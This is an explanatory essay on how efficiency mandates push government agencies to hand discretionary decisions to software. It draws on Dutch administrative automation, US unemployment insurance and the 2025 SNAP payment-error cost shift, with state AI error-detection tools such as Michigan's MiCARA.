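# Efficiency mandates and the erosion of official discretion when governments delegate decisions to AI

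## Discretion, caseloads and the move of decisions into software

Governments decide a very large number of individual cases every year, such as who receives unemployment benefit, who owes tax, who may stay as a refugee, and who pays a fine and how much. Legislatures write the rules and officials apply them. Because rules cannot cover every situation, the law usually leaves officials some room for judgment, which lawyers and political scientists call discretion. Since the 1960s agencies have moved more and more of this work to computers, which at first stored files and printed letters, later calculated entitlements, and in many programmes came to issue the decision itself. Most of the older systems used fixed rules or simple statistics, and agencies adopted machine learning and generative AI only later.

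An efficiency mandate is a statute, budget, executive order or target that requires an agency to make decisions faster, more cheaply or with fewer of the errors the government counts. An agency under such a mandate has an obvious reason to buy software. The concern is over-delegation, which means leaving more of a decision to software than the law allows or than the responsible official can explain or correct. The best-known failures, including automated debt notices in Australia and fraud accusations against Dutch parents who received childcare benefit, led to court cases and public inquiries. It is harder to tell whether mandates cause over-delegation than these scandals suggest, partly because officials who work without such software also make bad decisions when they have too many cases.

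### Two lawful answers to one application

When a Dutch student applies for a grant, the state subtracts the contribution it expects from her parents, unless they count as unwilling to pay. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) gives this rule as an example of the judgments that officials make all day. Suppose the student's father earns well, has not spoken to her for two years, and once sent her money for books. One official may find him unwilling and pay the full grant, while another may read the book money as a sign of willingness and subtract his share. Both decisions are lawful, so the student's income for the year depends on which official handles her file.

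Discretion here means the room the law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes or to weigh the facts of a case. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (Goldsmith and Yang, 2025) quotes an older definition by the legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, the freedom to "make a choice among possible courses of action and inaction". Under this definition, an official who leaves a file at the bottom of the pile has also made a choice, and for someone waiting for money it may be the choice that matters most.

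Longer rulebooks do not reliably reduce officials' discretion. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, the American political scientist Lipsky (1980) observed that welfare regulations had grown so long and changed so often that staff could consistently enforce only the most basic ones and chose which of the others to enforce.

### How staff cope with too many cases

Nearly all later work on the subject starts from Lipsky's book. He studied teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, and called their workplaces street-level bureaucracies, meaning agencies whose frontline staff shape policy in practice by deciding individual cases. On his account, a city's welfare policy is the sum of its welfare workers' decisions.

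Lipsky argued that such staff have a job nobody could do as described. They should respond to each person individually, but they have too many people and too little time, their goals conflict, and their performance is hard to measure. Demand for a free service also grows to meet the supply. Most staff still want to do a good job in some way, so they cope by organising their work to hold down demand and stretch their resources. They also lower their idea of what the job requires and think less of their clients, which makes a poor result easier to accept.

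Officials often cope with heavy caseloads by rationing services, and the simplest way to do this is to make people wait. A queue uses few of the agency's resources because it mostly takes up the applicants' time. Lipsky cites a New York welfare office that shut its doors at noon rather than admit more applicants for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, than its staff could process that day. Paperwork has a similar effect. New York City scrutinised claims more closely and asked for more documents at seven welfare centres, which cut acceptance rates for new cases there by 17 percent. Agencies also ration information, since people do not apply for benefits they have not heard of.

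Routines also save time within the encounter. Lipsky describes a study by Carl Hosticka of two legal aid offices, set up partly because other lawyers neglected the poor, where lawyers used a form to conduct interviews. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyer interrupted the client 10.4 times and the client interrupted the lawyer 3.8 times. Clients kept trying to tell their stories their own way, and lawyers kept steering them back to the form's categories, so clients' situations had to fit the form even though no computer was involved.

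Frontline workers are also drawn to easy cases. The summary of Lipsky's book by its publisher, the Russell Sage Foundation, lists "screening applicants for qualities their organizations favor" among the coping practices. Lipsky gives the example of drug treatment centres, which set strict entry requirements while they were scarce and turned away people they judged too difficult to help. They accepted such people once centres multiplied and had to compete for patients. He also describes a life insurance industry scheme of the late 1960s that was supposed to fund investment in Black ghettos. Staff processed the loans in the usual way, and the money tended to go to people who could have borrowed anyway.

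Lipsky's theory implies that efficiency alone will not fix this. If an agency becomes quicker or kinder, more people come, and unless its resources grow too, it will start rationing somewhere else. Lipsky built the theory from observation and other people's studies, and warned that readers would find exceptions. But he was confident that discretion would last, because many situations are too complicated for a programmed format and because the public wants compassion from officials as well as impartiality. He wrote that society was not prepared to "abandon decisions about people and discretionary intervention to machines", but at least one Dutch ministry was by then well into that process.

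### From the street to the screen to the system

Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, described a shift from street-level to screen-level and then to system-level bureaucracy. In a screen-level bureaucracy, staff still handle cases but work through forms and decision trees on a computer. In a system-level bureaucracy, software decides the cases, and the people who design it make the real choices.

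| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive: they store data | Leading: they assess cases | Decisive: they carry out and control the whole process |
| Human part in individual cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Staff at the core of the agency | Case managers | Production managers | System designers |
| Legal rules | Open, with ample discretion | Detailed, with little discretion | Detailed, with none for those who carry them out |

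Student grants went through all three stages. Until the mid-1960s, officials judged each applicant's talent and need themselves. They estimated the income of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. Sometimes the head of the department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education.

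Computers were brought in to store records and print letters, but automating each step required standardizing the one before it. Printing decisions required a fixed list of decision types, which required a standard way of assessing cases, which in turn required standard data. By the early 1980s an allocating officer could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Officers were still formally responsible for the decisions, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they "merely pressed a button". A new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in elaborate detail only in 1986. After that, staff typed in the forms, the computer produced and printed the decision, and a person looked at the case only if the student objected. From the later 1990s the typists' jobs also began to disappear, since applicants could enter their own data.

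Officials had in effect stopped making decisions some years before the legislature changed their role. Bovens and Zouridis note that there was never an explicit debate about whether this was desirable. Over-delegation can therefore begin without anyone deciding to delegate.

Traffic fines changed much faster, and the legislature led the change. Until 1990 speeding fell under criminal law. A police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge made the final decision. The new system put the offence under administrative law and gave collection to a central agency, the CJIB, whose computers turned camera records into fines with no human step. The fine for driving fifteen kilometres an hour over the limit was now the same whatever the circumstances. Prosecutors could no longer lower it even for a driver who proved that a road sign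 had been missing.

Bovens and Zouridis saw gains as well as losses in the move to software. It keeps officials' personal observations, such as whether an applicant came by car, out of the decision. They also cite research in comparable agencies in which legal quality rose strongly when expert systems (programs that apply coded rules to a case) fully supported the decision. But they were concerned that discretion had moved to the systems' designers, who decide for everyone at once what a vague term means, which definition to use and which databases to connect. For example, designers coded one reading of the law on students' travel expenses into the grant system, and an administrative court later rejected that reading. Bovens and Zouridis also worried that a system with no place for unusual facts can be arbitrary, since it treats different people as if they were the same. They proposed parliamentary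 review of how agencies turn law into code, publication of the decision trees, and hardship clauses, which let citizens put special circumstances to the agency.

They limited the argument to what they called decision factories, large agencies that handle thousands of cases under a legal framework. Laws in if/then form are easy to turn into code, unlike laws that list interests for an official to weigh. They thought that even a big agency moves its decisions into software only when legal experts and system designers form a dominant coalition and efficiency-minded managers back it. This is about as close as the 2002 article comes to discussing mandates, and it suggests that pressure for efficiency works together with how the law is written.

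Eighteen years later, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) revised the account with two more Dutch cases. When parents register a birth with the municipality, the data go to the Social Insurance Bank, which sends the parents a child benefit application to check. Software made 77 percent of these decisions in 2014, for a scheme with just under two million claimants. Staff decided the rest, which a rule had marked as possible fraud or which involved another country. In income tax, software settled about 90 percent of 11 million returns a year. Both systems used plain calculations rather than artificial intelligence.

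The revision adds three points to the older account. First, agencies now form chains. The tax office's figure for a person's income goes into a national database, and other agencies use it to means-test their own benefits, so a mistake spreads from one agency to the next. Second, mistakes are hard to correct, because some systems cannot delete a wrong entry and staff can only attach a note. Third, in both cases the researchers found the decision rules nearly untraceable, because the programs had grown over so many years that even the agencies' IT experts could not separate the rules from the surrounding process. Officials cannot explain a rule that nobody can find, so this is an instance of over-delegation, even though no scandal was involved.

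Discretion had also moved further than predicted in the 2002 article. At the CJIB, a small group of developers, housed apart from the main operation, proposed new applications and links of their own. Data analysts searched for patterns that separate likely fraud from ordinary mistakes. Ministers and senior managers still had to approve the results, so formal authority had not changed. But even where a person still made the decision, as with small businesses' taxes, software selected which cases that person saw.

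### Whether software removes judgment, moves it or improves on it

*Street-Level Bureaucracy and E-Government* (Buffat, 2015) names two positions in this debate. The curtailment thesis holds that technology reduces or abolishes the discretion of frontline staff, while the enablement thesis holds that it gives them new means to act. Others, especially American administrative lawyers, question whether human discretion is worth preserving.

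Those who hold the curtailment view point to fixed fields, pre-set rules and supervisors who can see every departure from them. De Boer and Raaphorst (2021) tested this view in *Automation and discretion*, using a survey of 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Of these inspectors, 82 worked with INSPECT, a program that turned their observations into a verdict, and they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. Inspectors who used INSPECT reported less freedom, but the effect was small (a standardised coefficient of −0.09) and significant only at the 10 percent level. They also reported a more rule-bound style of enforcement (0.10). According to the curtailment view, the lost freedom should explain the stricter style, but it did not. De Boer and Raaphorst suggest that the program steered behaviour directly, through what inspectors had to fill in. The survey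 took place at one moment and measured perceived discretion with a single question, so it is weak evidence for or against the curtailment view. Still, it raises the possibility that software changes what officials do without their feeling that they have lost discretion.

Other researchers argue that discretion can survive automation. In a Dutch subsidy scheme that Jorna and Wagenaar studied in 2007, the computer recorded social workers' decisions but not how much judgment had gone into them. Zouridis and colleagues add that in complex areas of law, staff can influence an outcome through what they enter. Goldsmith and Yang extend this to AI, which they think redistributes discretion across the levels of an agency. In their view, machines take the routine work, and people gain time and better information for hard cases. One of their examples is SALER, a program in the Spanish region of Valencia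 that flags irregularities in public purchasing. Civil servants treat its alerts as a starting point and may override them. Their paper is conceptual and its cases are illustrations. The optimistic half of its argument also assumes that staff will spend the hours software frees on hard cases, which an efficiency mandate may prevent. If the budget has already cut those hours, discretion moves up the agency and lower-level staff gain nothing in return.

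The main proponents of the third position are Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*. Officials tire and forget. They favour evidence that confirms what they already believe, and race and gender affect their judgments. Decisions on US social security disability benefits differ markedly from one official to the next, and criminal sentences vary with the race of the defendant. One program applied across a whole country would treat like cases more alike, and an agency can repair a program more easily than it can retrain a large workforce. Coglianese and Lai cite research on bail which estimated that machine learning could cut the number of people in jail by up to 42 percent with no change in crime. They accept that software may learn bias from past decisions, but argue that it need only do better than the people who decide now.

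Much of this is hard to dispute. The Dutch official who thought girls should sew was exercising discretion. But Coglianese and Lai attach preconditions, and the dispute with Lipsky depends on them. The agency needs the money and expertise to build, test and oversee the system, and plentiful data from circumstances like those in which the system will be used. It also needs a goal that someone can state with mathematical precision, including how much accuracy to give up for how much fairness. Coglianese and Lai say that "fairness" or "reasonableness" is not precise enough as it stands.

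In the case of the father who sent book money, a designer could define "unwilling" as having paid nothing for twelve months. Every student would then get the same test, and this student would fail it because of one small payment. Whether that is fairer overall depends on how many such students there are and on whether any of them can still reach a person with the power to look again. A practical difficulty is that the agencies with the worst backlogs are the likeliest to want automation quickly, and they are poorly placed to meet the precondition about money and expertise. The argument for automation is strongest for a well-funded agency with a clear aim and time to test, but such agencies rarely receive a mandate to decide faster with fewer resources.

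### What pressure does to human decisions

American unemployment insurance during the pandemic shows how a largely human process behaves under caseload pressure, when staff have more cases than they can decide with the care the rules assume. The programme pays people who lost their job through no fault of their own. States decide the claims, while the federal government sets standards and pays for most of the administration. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how performance is measured. A state should make 87 percent of first payments within two or three weeks, depending on its rules. Each quarter, auditors also score a sample of 60 to 100 decisions on fact-finding, use of the law and written reasons. A decision needs at least 95 points out of 100 to pass, and a state's performance is acceptable if 75 percent of its decisions pass. Even in the quiet decade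 from 2010 to 2019, states reached that level only 52 percent of the time.

Claims then rose to 11 to 33 times the volume of the preceding three months, and staff had to learn three new federal programmes. Federal administrative funding depends on the number of claims, which had been at a historic low, so the agencies entered the crisis understaffed. Minnesota had about 1,500 employees but would have needed about 4,000 under the federal funding model. Hiring helped less than one might expect, because official training takes six to eight weeks and real competence takes far longer. One employee in California still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. When California's agency brought in new people, certain tasks took two to five times as long because experienced staff had to train the new hires.

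| Measure | Just before the pandemic | Low point |
|---|---|---|
| First payments made within three weeks | About 90% | Nearly 50% |
| Audited decisions that passed | Over 80% | Below 60% |

The share of payments made on time did not rise back above 80 percent until 2023. Early in the pandemic, about 250,000 people, a tenth of first-time applicants, waited more than 70 days for their first payment. Federal auditors later estimated that fraudulent payments over the whole period totaled 100 to 135 billion dollars, or 11 to 15 percent of all benefits paid.

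The numbers do not isolate the effect of caseload, because the new programmes were also confusing, organised fraud was heavy, and many states ran on computer systems from the 1970s and 1980s. They do show that an agency under pressure can lose both speed and care. Any later comparison between software and officials therefore needs to specify whether the officials had time to read the file or had ten times the usual number of files. Heavy caseloads also make AI tools appealing. Ho and colleagues mention an understaffed state agency that credited an AI system with clearing a massive backlog of claims in a month.

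### Four kinds of efficiency mandate

Caseload pressure can come from events, whereas mandates come from a legislature, a treasury or a court. Mandates take different forms, and each may lead to over-delegation in a different way. These are hypotheses about how agencies behave, and testing them requires evidence from particular schemes.

Deadlines encourage officials to agree with a system's recommendations, because an official who reads the file and disagrees has to write down why, while one who agrees can move on. This worsens automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information shows that it is wrong. The bias matters most where the law relies on a human in the loop, a person who must approve or can change the output before it takes effect, because a person who approves everything provides no safeguard. Bovens and Zouridis had a hint of this in 2002. In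 the research they cite on expert systems, most errors arose where the system covered only part of the problem and civil servants relied on it for the rest.

The pressure a deadline creates depends on the consequences of missing it. In unemployment insurance, a state that falls short must write a corrective action plan, and states submitted 874 in 2022. The only harsher sanction is to withdraw all administrative funding, which the federal government appears never to have done. In food assistance, which has a 30-day limit, a federal judge ordered Missouri's social services department to propose a compliance plan and report to the court every month. Ho and colleagues argue that states can end up choosing between missing a deadline and breaching merit staffing, the US rule that civil servants hired on merit must make certain benefit decisions.

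Federal law makes states with high payment error rates in food assistance share the cost, but it does not penalize them for wrongly refusing applicants. Agencies therefore have reason to buy software that finds grounds to doubt an applicant, and little reason to check whether those doubts are justified. The penalty also gives individual officials a reason to follow the software, because an official who wrongly overrides it is personally responsible for a counted error, while the blame for wrongly following it is shared.

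A savings target affects decisions earlier, before anyone opens a file. Once a budget includes a sum from recovered debts or reduced benefits, the agency has to make enough decisions to reach that sum. Checking cases one by one may yield less than the forecast, either because staff are too slow or because the debts do not exist. Software can produce enough decisions, but the agency may be tempted to send them out unchecked and leave recipients to prove any errors, which in effect hands the official's task of establishing the facts to the citizen.

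Staff cuts remove the officials who would check the software. Ho and colleagues describe the programme of the Department of Government Efficiency, which the second Trump administration set up in 2025, as mass staff cuts with untested AI filling the gaps. Under that approach, the software replaces experienced officials from the first day instead of working alongside them. A staff cut is also the efficiency mandate that takes longest to undo. A legislature can relax a deadline or suspend a penalty within weeks, but an agency that has let its adjudicators go must recruit new ones, train them for two months, and wait some years until they know enough to tell when the software is wrong.

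## US food assistance and the law that bills states for payment errors

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which many Americans still call food stamps, helps roughly 36 million people buy groceries. The federal government has always paid for the benefits, while states take the applications, interview the applicants and decide who qualifies and for how much. Until recently, a state that got the amounts wrong was therefore mostly misspending federal money. In July 2025 Congress passed H.R. 1, which its supporters call the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. It requires most states with high payment error rates to pay part of the benefits from October 2027. The law is in effect an efficiency mandate, and the sums are large enough to change how a state runs its welfare offices. Several states have already bought AI tools to find errors, although no state has yet received a bill.

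### How auditors calculate the error rate

Every state checks a random sample of the households that receive SNAP. Reviewers reopen each file, interview the household again and work out the correct benefit, with more time per case than the original caseworker had. Federal auditors then re-check about a third of the sample and estimate a value for any case the reviewers could not finish. In the fiscal year ending in September 2023, reviewers covered 45,467 of 22.2 million households. In their Brookings Institution analysis, *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) estimate that this checking costs about $100 million a year.

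The payment error rate is the sum of all overpayments and underpayments divided by all the benefits paid. The two do not cancel out, so a state that gives one family $100 too much and another $100 too little has $200 of errors. For fiscal 2026, auditors ignore any error of $58 or less. The national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62 percent, or about $10.1 billion, according to *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years* (Henderson, 2026). Most of these errors are honest mistakes, and the rate does not measure fraud.

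The table shows how different mistakes count for a household that should receive $400 a month.

| What the state does | Error that auditors count |
|---|---|
| Pays $450 | $0, because the difference is under the threshold |
| Pays $500 | $100 |
| Pays $300 | $100 |
| Pays $400, but skips a required procedure | In some cases the full $400 |
| Refuses the household | $0 |

A caseworker who pays an eligible family before the paperwork is complete may therefore add the whole benefit to the state's errors, while wrongly refusing the same family adds nothing to them.

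### What the law charges

States also paid for errors before 2025, but rarely. Since 2002, the federal government has been able to fine a state only if its error rate was clearly above the national average for two years in a row. A rate counts as clearly above average if the bottom of the range in which the state's true rate probably lies exceeds 105 percent of the national rate. These fines still exist. The new charge is added to them and depends only on the state's measured error rate.

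| Measured payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual bill for a state with $2 billion in benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

This state would owe $100 million if auditors measured its error rate at 7.9 percent and $200 million if they measured it at 8.1 percent. An additional $4 million in misdirected benefits would therefore add $100 million to its bill.

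Congress also delayed the charge for states with an error rate of 13.33 percent or higher in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The delay, which some people call the "Alaska carveout", ends by fiscal 2030. While it lasts, a state with $2 billion in benefits would owe $300 million at a rate of 13.2 percent and nothing at 13.4 percent. Based on the 2025 rates, six states and Washington, D.C., qualify for the delay, nine states pay nothing because their rates are below 6 percent, and the other 35 would owe something. For the first year, a state may choose its 2025 or its 2026 rate. After that, the charge depends on the rate three years earlier, so caseworkers' decisions today affect a budget that the state has not yet written.

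The same law cut the federal share of administrative costs from 50 to 25 percent in October 2026, a year before it began billing states for payment errors. The cut made it more expensive for states to employ the caseworkers who might prevent those errors. For a caseworker who costs, say, $80,000 a year, the state's share rose from $40,000 to $60,000. The state's share of software costs rose too, but a state can buy software for the price of a dozen or so caseworkers.

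Supporters say the charge makes states accountable. The House Agriculture Committee (2026) calls it a "modest state benefit share" and expects the law's SNAP provisions, which also include work rules, to save almost $200 billion over a decade. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects to letting high-error states "keep billing federal taxpayers for improper SNAP benefits". The argument has some merit. A state that decides how to spend $2 billion of federal money has a weak incentive to spend it carefully, and five states (Idaho, South Dakota, Vermont, Wisconsin and Wyoming) have kept their payment error rates below 6 percent every year since 2022.

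### How much of the bill is luck

Federal auditors review only a small sample of each state's cases, ranging from 155 in Delaware to 428 in Wisconsin in fiscal 2023. Bauer and Schanzenbach report an average standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the range likely to contain a state's true error rate is about 4.4 points wide on average, while the steps in the charge are only 2 points wide. In Alaska the range is about 15 points wide.

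They calculated what this would have meant with the 2023 figures. Montana would have had a 52 percent chance of owing 5 percent of its benefit costs and a 48 percent chance of owing nothing. Arkansas could have landed on any of the four steps, with a 50 percent chance of owing 10 percent and a 37 percent chance of owing 15 percent. California's measured rate was close to the threshold for the worst performers, so sampling error alone could have decided whether it owed nothing or more than $2 billion. Actual error rates also vary a lot from year to year. Between 2022 and 2025, 43 states had rates on at least two different steps, and North Carolina had rates on all four.

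Bauer and Schanzenbach conclude that a state's honest efforts to improve may never show in its rate. That is true of any single year, but those efforts still lower the bill a state can expect on average. Suppose the same $2 billion state has a true rate of 7.9 percent, meaning the rate auditors would find if they checked every household. With a standard error of 1.1 points and ordinary bell-curve sampling, it has about a 49 percent chance of a $100 million bill and a 44 percent chance of a $200 million one, with small chances of owing nothing or $300 million. The average is about $145 million. If the state cuts its true rate by one point, to 6.9 percent, the average bill falls to about $95 million, though the state still has a one in six chance of owing $200 million or more.

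The incentive therefore remains despite the noise, and it is stronger than it looks. Cutting the rate by one point removes $20 million of errors and saves the state $50 million on average, or $2.50 for every dollar of error. A tool that costs $1 million pays for itself within a year if it removes $400,000 of counted errors. With a return that high, a finance department does not need much proof that a product works before buying it. The state saves the same amount whether staff correct a household's benefit or turn the household away.

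### Refusals, which cost the state nothing

Federal auditors do check denials, but they report them as a separate figure, the case and procedural error rate. Ho and colleagues report that 34 percent of denials were improper in 2019 and 45 percent in 2023. States pay no penalty for a high rate. The 2025 law cannot explain the rise, which came before it. Ho and colleagues also doubt that the pandemic explains it, because applications grew by only about a tenth.

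The 45 percent of denials counted as improper include those where the agency reached the wrong answer and those where it got the procedure wrong, for instance by giving the applicant inadequate notice of the reasons. Some of these applicants did not qualify anyway, so the figure does not show how many eligible people went without food benefits. Even so, a process with this many defective refusals is a poor base for a system that rewards caution.

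Suppose an applicant cleans houses for several families and earns a different amount each week. A program compares the income on her form with an employer database, finds a mismatch and flags the file. Her caseworker has read the form and believes her. If he approves the application and a reviewer later disagrees about the income, the error counts against the state. He can instead ask her in writing for proof of earnings from each client. Two of them do not reply, the time limit passes, and the office closes the case. Nobody has decided that she is ineligible, and the state's payment error rate has gone down slightly. Paperwork at the New York welfare centres in Lipsky's book worked in much the same way, although that agency was holding down its caseload and this one would be keeping its error rate low.

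The mandate can also help families. Underpayments count as errors, so states gain by finding families who receive too little. A family that receives too much may later have to repay it, even if the office made the mistake, and an early check can prevent that debt. But these benefits go only to people whose applications the state approves. To balance the incentive, Congress would have to charge states for wrongful refusals too, and federal auditors already collect the data needed to do this.

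### The tools that states have bought

The best-documented tool is Michigan's Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), which combines AI with fixed rules to look for mistakes and inconsistencies before staff approve a case. States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that it runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for machine learning and generative AI. The state has also used software for some years to read scanned documents, such as pay stubs, and enter the figures.

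David Knezek, the chief operating officer of Michigan's health department, told state senators in March 2026 that staff could check only a small number of cases by hand, whereas the tool would let the department scan every case before the money went out and choose the riskiest for closer review. A spokesperson linked the tool directly to H.R. 1. This is good evidence that the mandate led to the purchase, or at least sped it up.

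Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* reports that the tool carried out 17,500 reviews in three months and found $150,000 in potential errors, citing an investigation that Rebecca Plevin published with the news outlet Proof News in November 2026. Knezek called this "a massive improvement". The errors found average less than nine dollars per review. Their value could be several times greater if the $150,000 covers only one month's benefits, since most awards run for six months or more. Even so, a state that issues $2 billion in benefits a year needs to remove $20 million of errors a year to lower its payment error rate by one percentage point.

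MiCARA marks potential errors, and Michigan has not disclosed how often a case it marks turns out to be correct. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether the tool saves caseworkers' time or uses it up. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 applications contained a counted error, and a tool caught 80 of them but also wrongly marked a tenth of the other 900, caseworkers would have 170 marked files, 90 of which had no error. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any search for something uncommon.

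It applies even more to fraud, which is much rarer than error. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore who represents benefit recipients, told States Newsroom that fraud-detection programs produce many false alarms because there are few real cases to learn from. Michigan says its tool looks for payment errors, but Knezek also told the senators that it let staff target the cases "most likely for fraud". The difference matters to a family whose file is flagged, because a caseworker who expects a lie will read the same pay stub differently from one who expects an arithmetic mistake. Michigan has particular reason to be careful, since its automated unemployment system wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud after 2013.

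Other states have bought software from SAS, an analytics company. Its program for food assistance gives each possible error a risk score, so staff can start with the cases most likely to contain errors.

| State | Tool and cost | What is known of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, cost not reported | 17,500 reviews and $150,000 in potential errors in three months, no false-flag rate |
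| Nevada | SAS program, about $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments during the first two months, according to SAS |
| West Virginia | Same SAS program, nearly $900,000 | State expects full operation by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning, $4 million from the legislature | None yet |

Nevada's figure comes from the company that sold the program and covers only overpayments. The state says the software has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. Those are the right things to check, but two months is a short time to find out. In Florida, Representative Maxwell Frost and six other members of Congress wrote in August 2026 that they understood the urgency but were worried about spending $4 million on "relatively unproven technology". Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026), a radio interview with Plevin, also describes the systems as untested.

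Blake and States Newsroom describe no state that uses its tool to check refusals before they go out. The same software that compares an application with the rules could flag households that staff are about to turn down even though they seem to qualify. But the law bills states for payment errors, and states have bought tools to reduce those.

### The claim that staff still decide

In response to these worries, officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that the software assists caseworkers and does not replace them. Michigan's spokesperson, Erin Stover, said that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision".

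There is no reason to doubt this claim about who signs, but it is much weaker as a description of who decides. The Dutch student grant officers who merely pressed a button were formally responsible too. The claim means something only if a specialist has time to open a marked file, can see why the tool marked it, and is free to approve the application anyway. The payment error rate discourages such approvals, because a mistaken override leaves a counted error in the file. If the specialist instead asks for another document and the applicant gives up, no reviewer of payments will look at the case.

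A state could show that its staff make the decisions by publishing the override rate, the share of the tool's recommendations that specialists change, and the outcomes for applicants whose files the tool marked. An override rate close to zero would suggest either that the tool was very accurate or that staff had stopped checking, and re-examining a sample of marked files would show which. Comparing refusal rates for marked and unmarked files with similar incomes would show whether marking a file makes refusal more likely. None of the four states has reported such figures, so there is no evidence yet that these tools have led to over-delegation, and little evidence against it.

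Gilman thinks reviewers must know the software's limits, or they will defer to it. She also insists that an agency cannot blame its vendor. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer who represented people in the Michigan unemployment cases, worries more about the companies, which she thinks are in effect writing regulations to save as much money as possible. Her criticism may be unfair to a vendor that codes the state's own rules. It fits risk scores better, because someone other than the caseworker has to choose how high a score must be to flag a file.

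### Thirty days, and only civil servants

While states bring their errors down, federal rules also require them to deliver benefits to eligible households within 30 days and, under the merit staffing rule, to have civil servants do the core work of deciding cases.

Many states already miss the deadline. In 2023, twenty of them delivered benefits on time in less than 80 percent of cases. Washington, D.C., did so in 48 percent of cases and Alaska in 39 percent. Alaska had 142 staff processing applications and said it needed nearly 200 to clear its backlog. In February 2024 the agriculture department sent warning letters to 32 states. Federal rules add to the work by requiring an interview with every applicant, usually during office hours. Ho and colleagues note that many people regard the interview requirement as the largest barrier to getting SNAP.

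Caseworkers who hurry make more mistakes, but checking every pay stub twice puts them behind. With enough staff, a state could be both fast and accurate. A state that is short of staff will look for help outside the civil service, from contractors or software, though the merit rules make that harder.

Those rules date from the 1930s. The Social Security Act of 1935 created unemployment insurance and other joint programmes but left states free to hire whom they liked. Reports soon followed that benefits were arriving weeks late because governors had filled the offices with political supporters. President Roosevelt complained to Congress in January 1939 of "incompetent and politically dominated personnel", and later that year Congress required states to hire on merit. Only four states had placed their unemployment staff under civil service rules by 1936, so most states had to build a civil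 service. The requirement was meant to bring in capable people and keep them in their jobs after an election.

SNAP's merit staffing rules came later. The Food Stamp Act of 1964, which founded the programme, gave states considerable freedom over how to run it. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, traces today's rules to the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 and to SNAP's own statute and regulations (FRAC, 2026). On its reading, these leave interviews, certification (the formal decision that a household qualifies), benefit calculations and case changes to civil servants.

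The rules developed around contractors, and it is far from clear how they apply to software. Federal agencies decide what a contractor may do by asking whether a task is "inherently governmental", a phrase borrowed from Circular A-76, a White House budget document of 1966. A task usually meets the test if it involves substantial discretion, such as a decision that significantly affects someone's property. Data processing counted as an ordinary commercial service that agencies should buy from private firms. The distinction worked tolerably well when computers printed cheques, but it breaks down when a program reads the evidence, because the same product then processes data and makes a large part of the judgment.

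Unemployment insurance has older and stricter merit rules, and federal guidance on how far states may automate its decisions is hard to reconcile. In January 2021 the Department of Labor told states that only merit staff may advise claimants on eligibility, analyse facts in order to decide a claim, or make the decision. It also banned automated findings of overpayment or fraud. Ho and colleagues read this as ruling out most automation, possibly including AI that only helps an adjudicator analyse a case. Yet the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states decide certain issues entirely by computer from a claimant's answers, provided that the facts lead to only one conclusion and that a person steps in when they do not.

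Because of this uncertainty, a state that clears a backlog with software risks breaking the merit rules, the conflict that Ho and colleagues describe. They do not want to abolish merit staffing, but they think it has held back sensible experiments as well as reckless ones. They also argue that agencies should have to test how well staff and software perform together, and that the law already requires this.

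FRAC instead blames the delays on low funding and the loss of staff, and says that past attempts to hand eligibility work to private companies led to more errors, longer delays and higher costs. It opposed a clause that would let private contractors certify SNAP households. The clause was in the House version of the farm bill, the package of farm and food laws that Congress renews every few years. According to APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, the clause would allow contractors when a state cannot process applications on time, for example in an emergency. Contracts could not explicitly reward delay or denial, but states could bring in contractors without the federal review that a "major change" in their operations normally requires.

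FRAC and Ho and colleagues may disagree less than they seem to, since both accept that agencies are short of people. Merit rules matter under the 2025 law because a civil servant with a secure job can approve a doubtful but probably eligible family, and explain why, with less to fear than a contractor whose firm wants its contract renewed. But that protection helps little if the specialist has ten minutes for each file. Merit rules also govern who must decide, not how much of the decision a program may prepare beforehand, so a state can comply with them on paper while a tool like MiCARA does most of the reading.

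Federal guidance on AI might have filled the gap. In 2023 President Biden ordered the agriculture and health departments to issue guidelines on AI in programmes such as SNAP and Medicaid, and the resulting guidelines covered civil rights, safety and data privacy. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Gilman says that the new administration has dropped the previous one's emphasis on fairness and accountability, and that lawyers for recipients now have little to rely on beyond the constitutional right to due process. Gilman reads that right as including a human review at some point. A review after the decision does little for somebody who needed the food that month, and it fails altogether if the reviewer cannot find out why the software flagged the case.

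### A shrinking caseload and a possible delay

SNAP has lost many recipients since the law passed. PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026) reported in November that 5.5 million people had lost benefits over the previous year. The administration has also proposed a rule that could remove about 6.3 million more by fiscal 2029.

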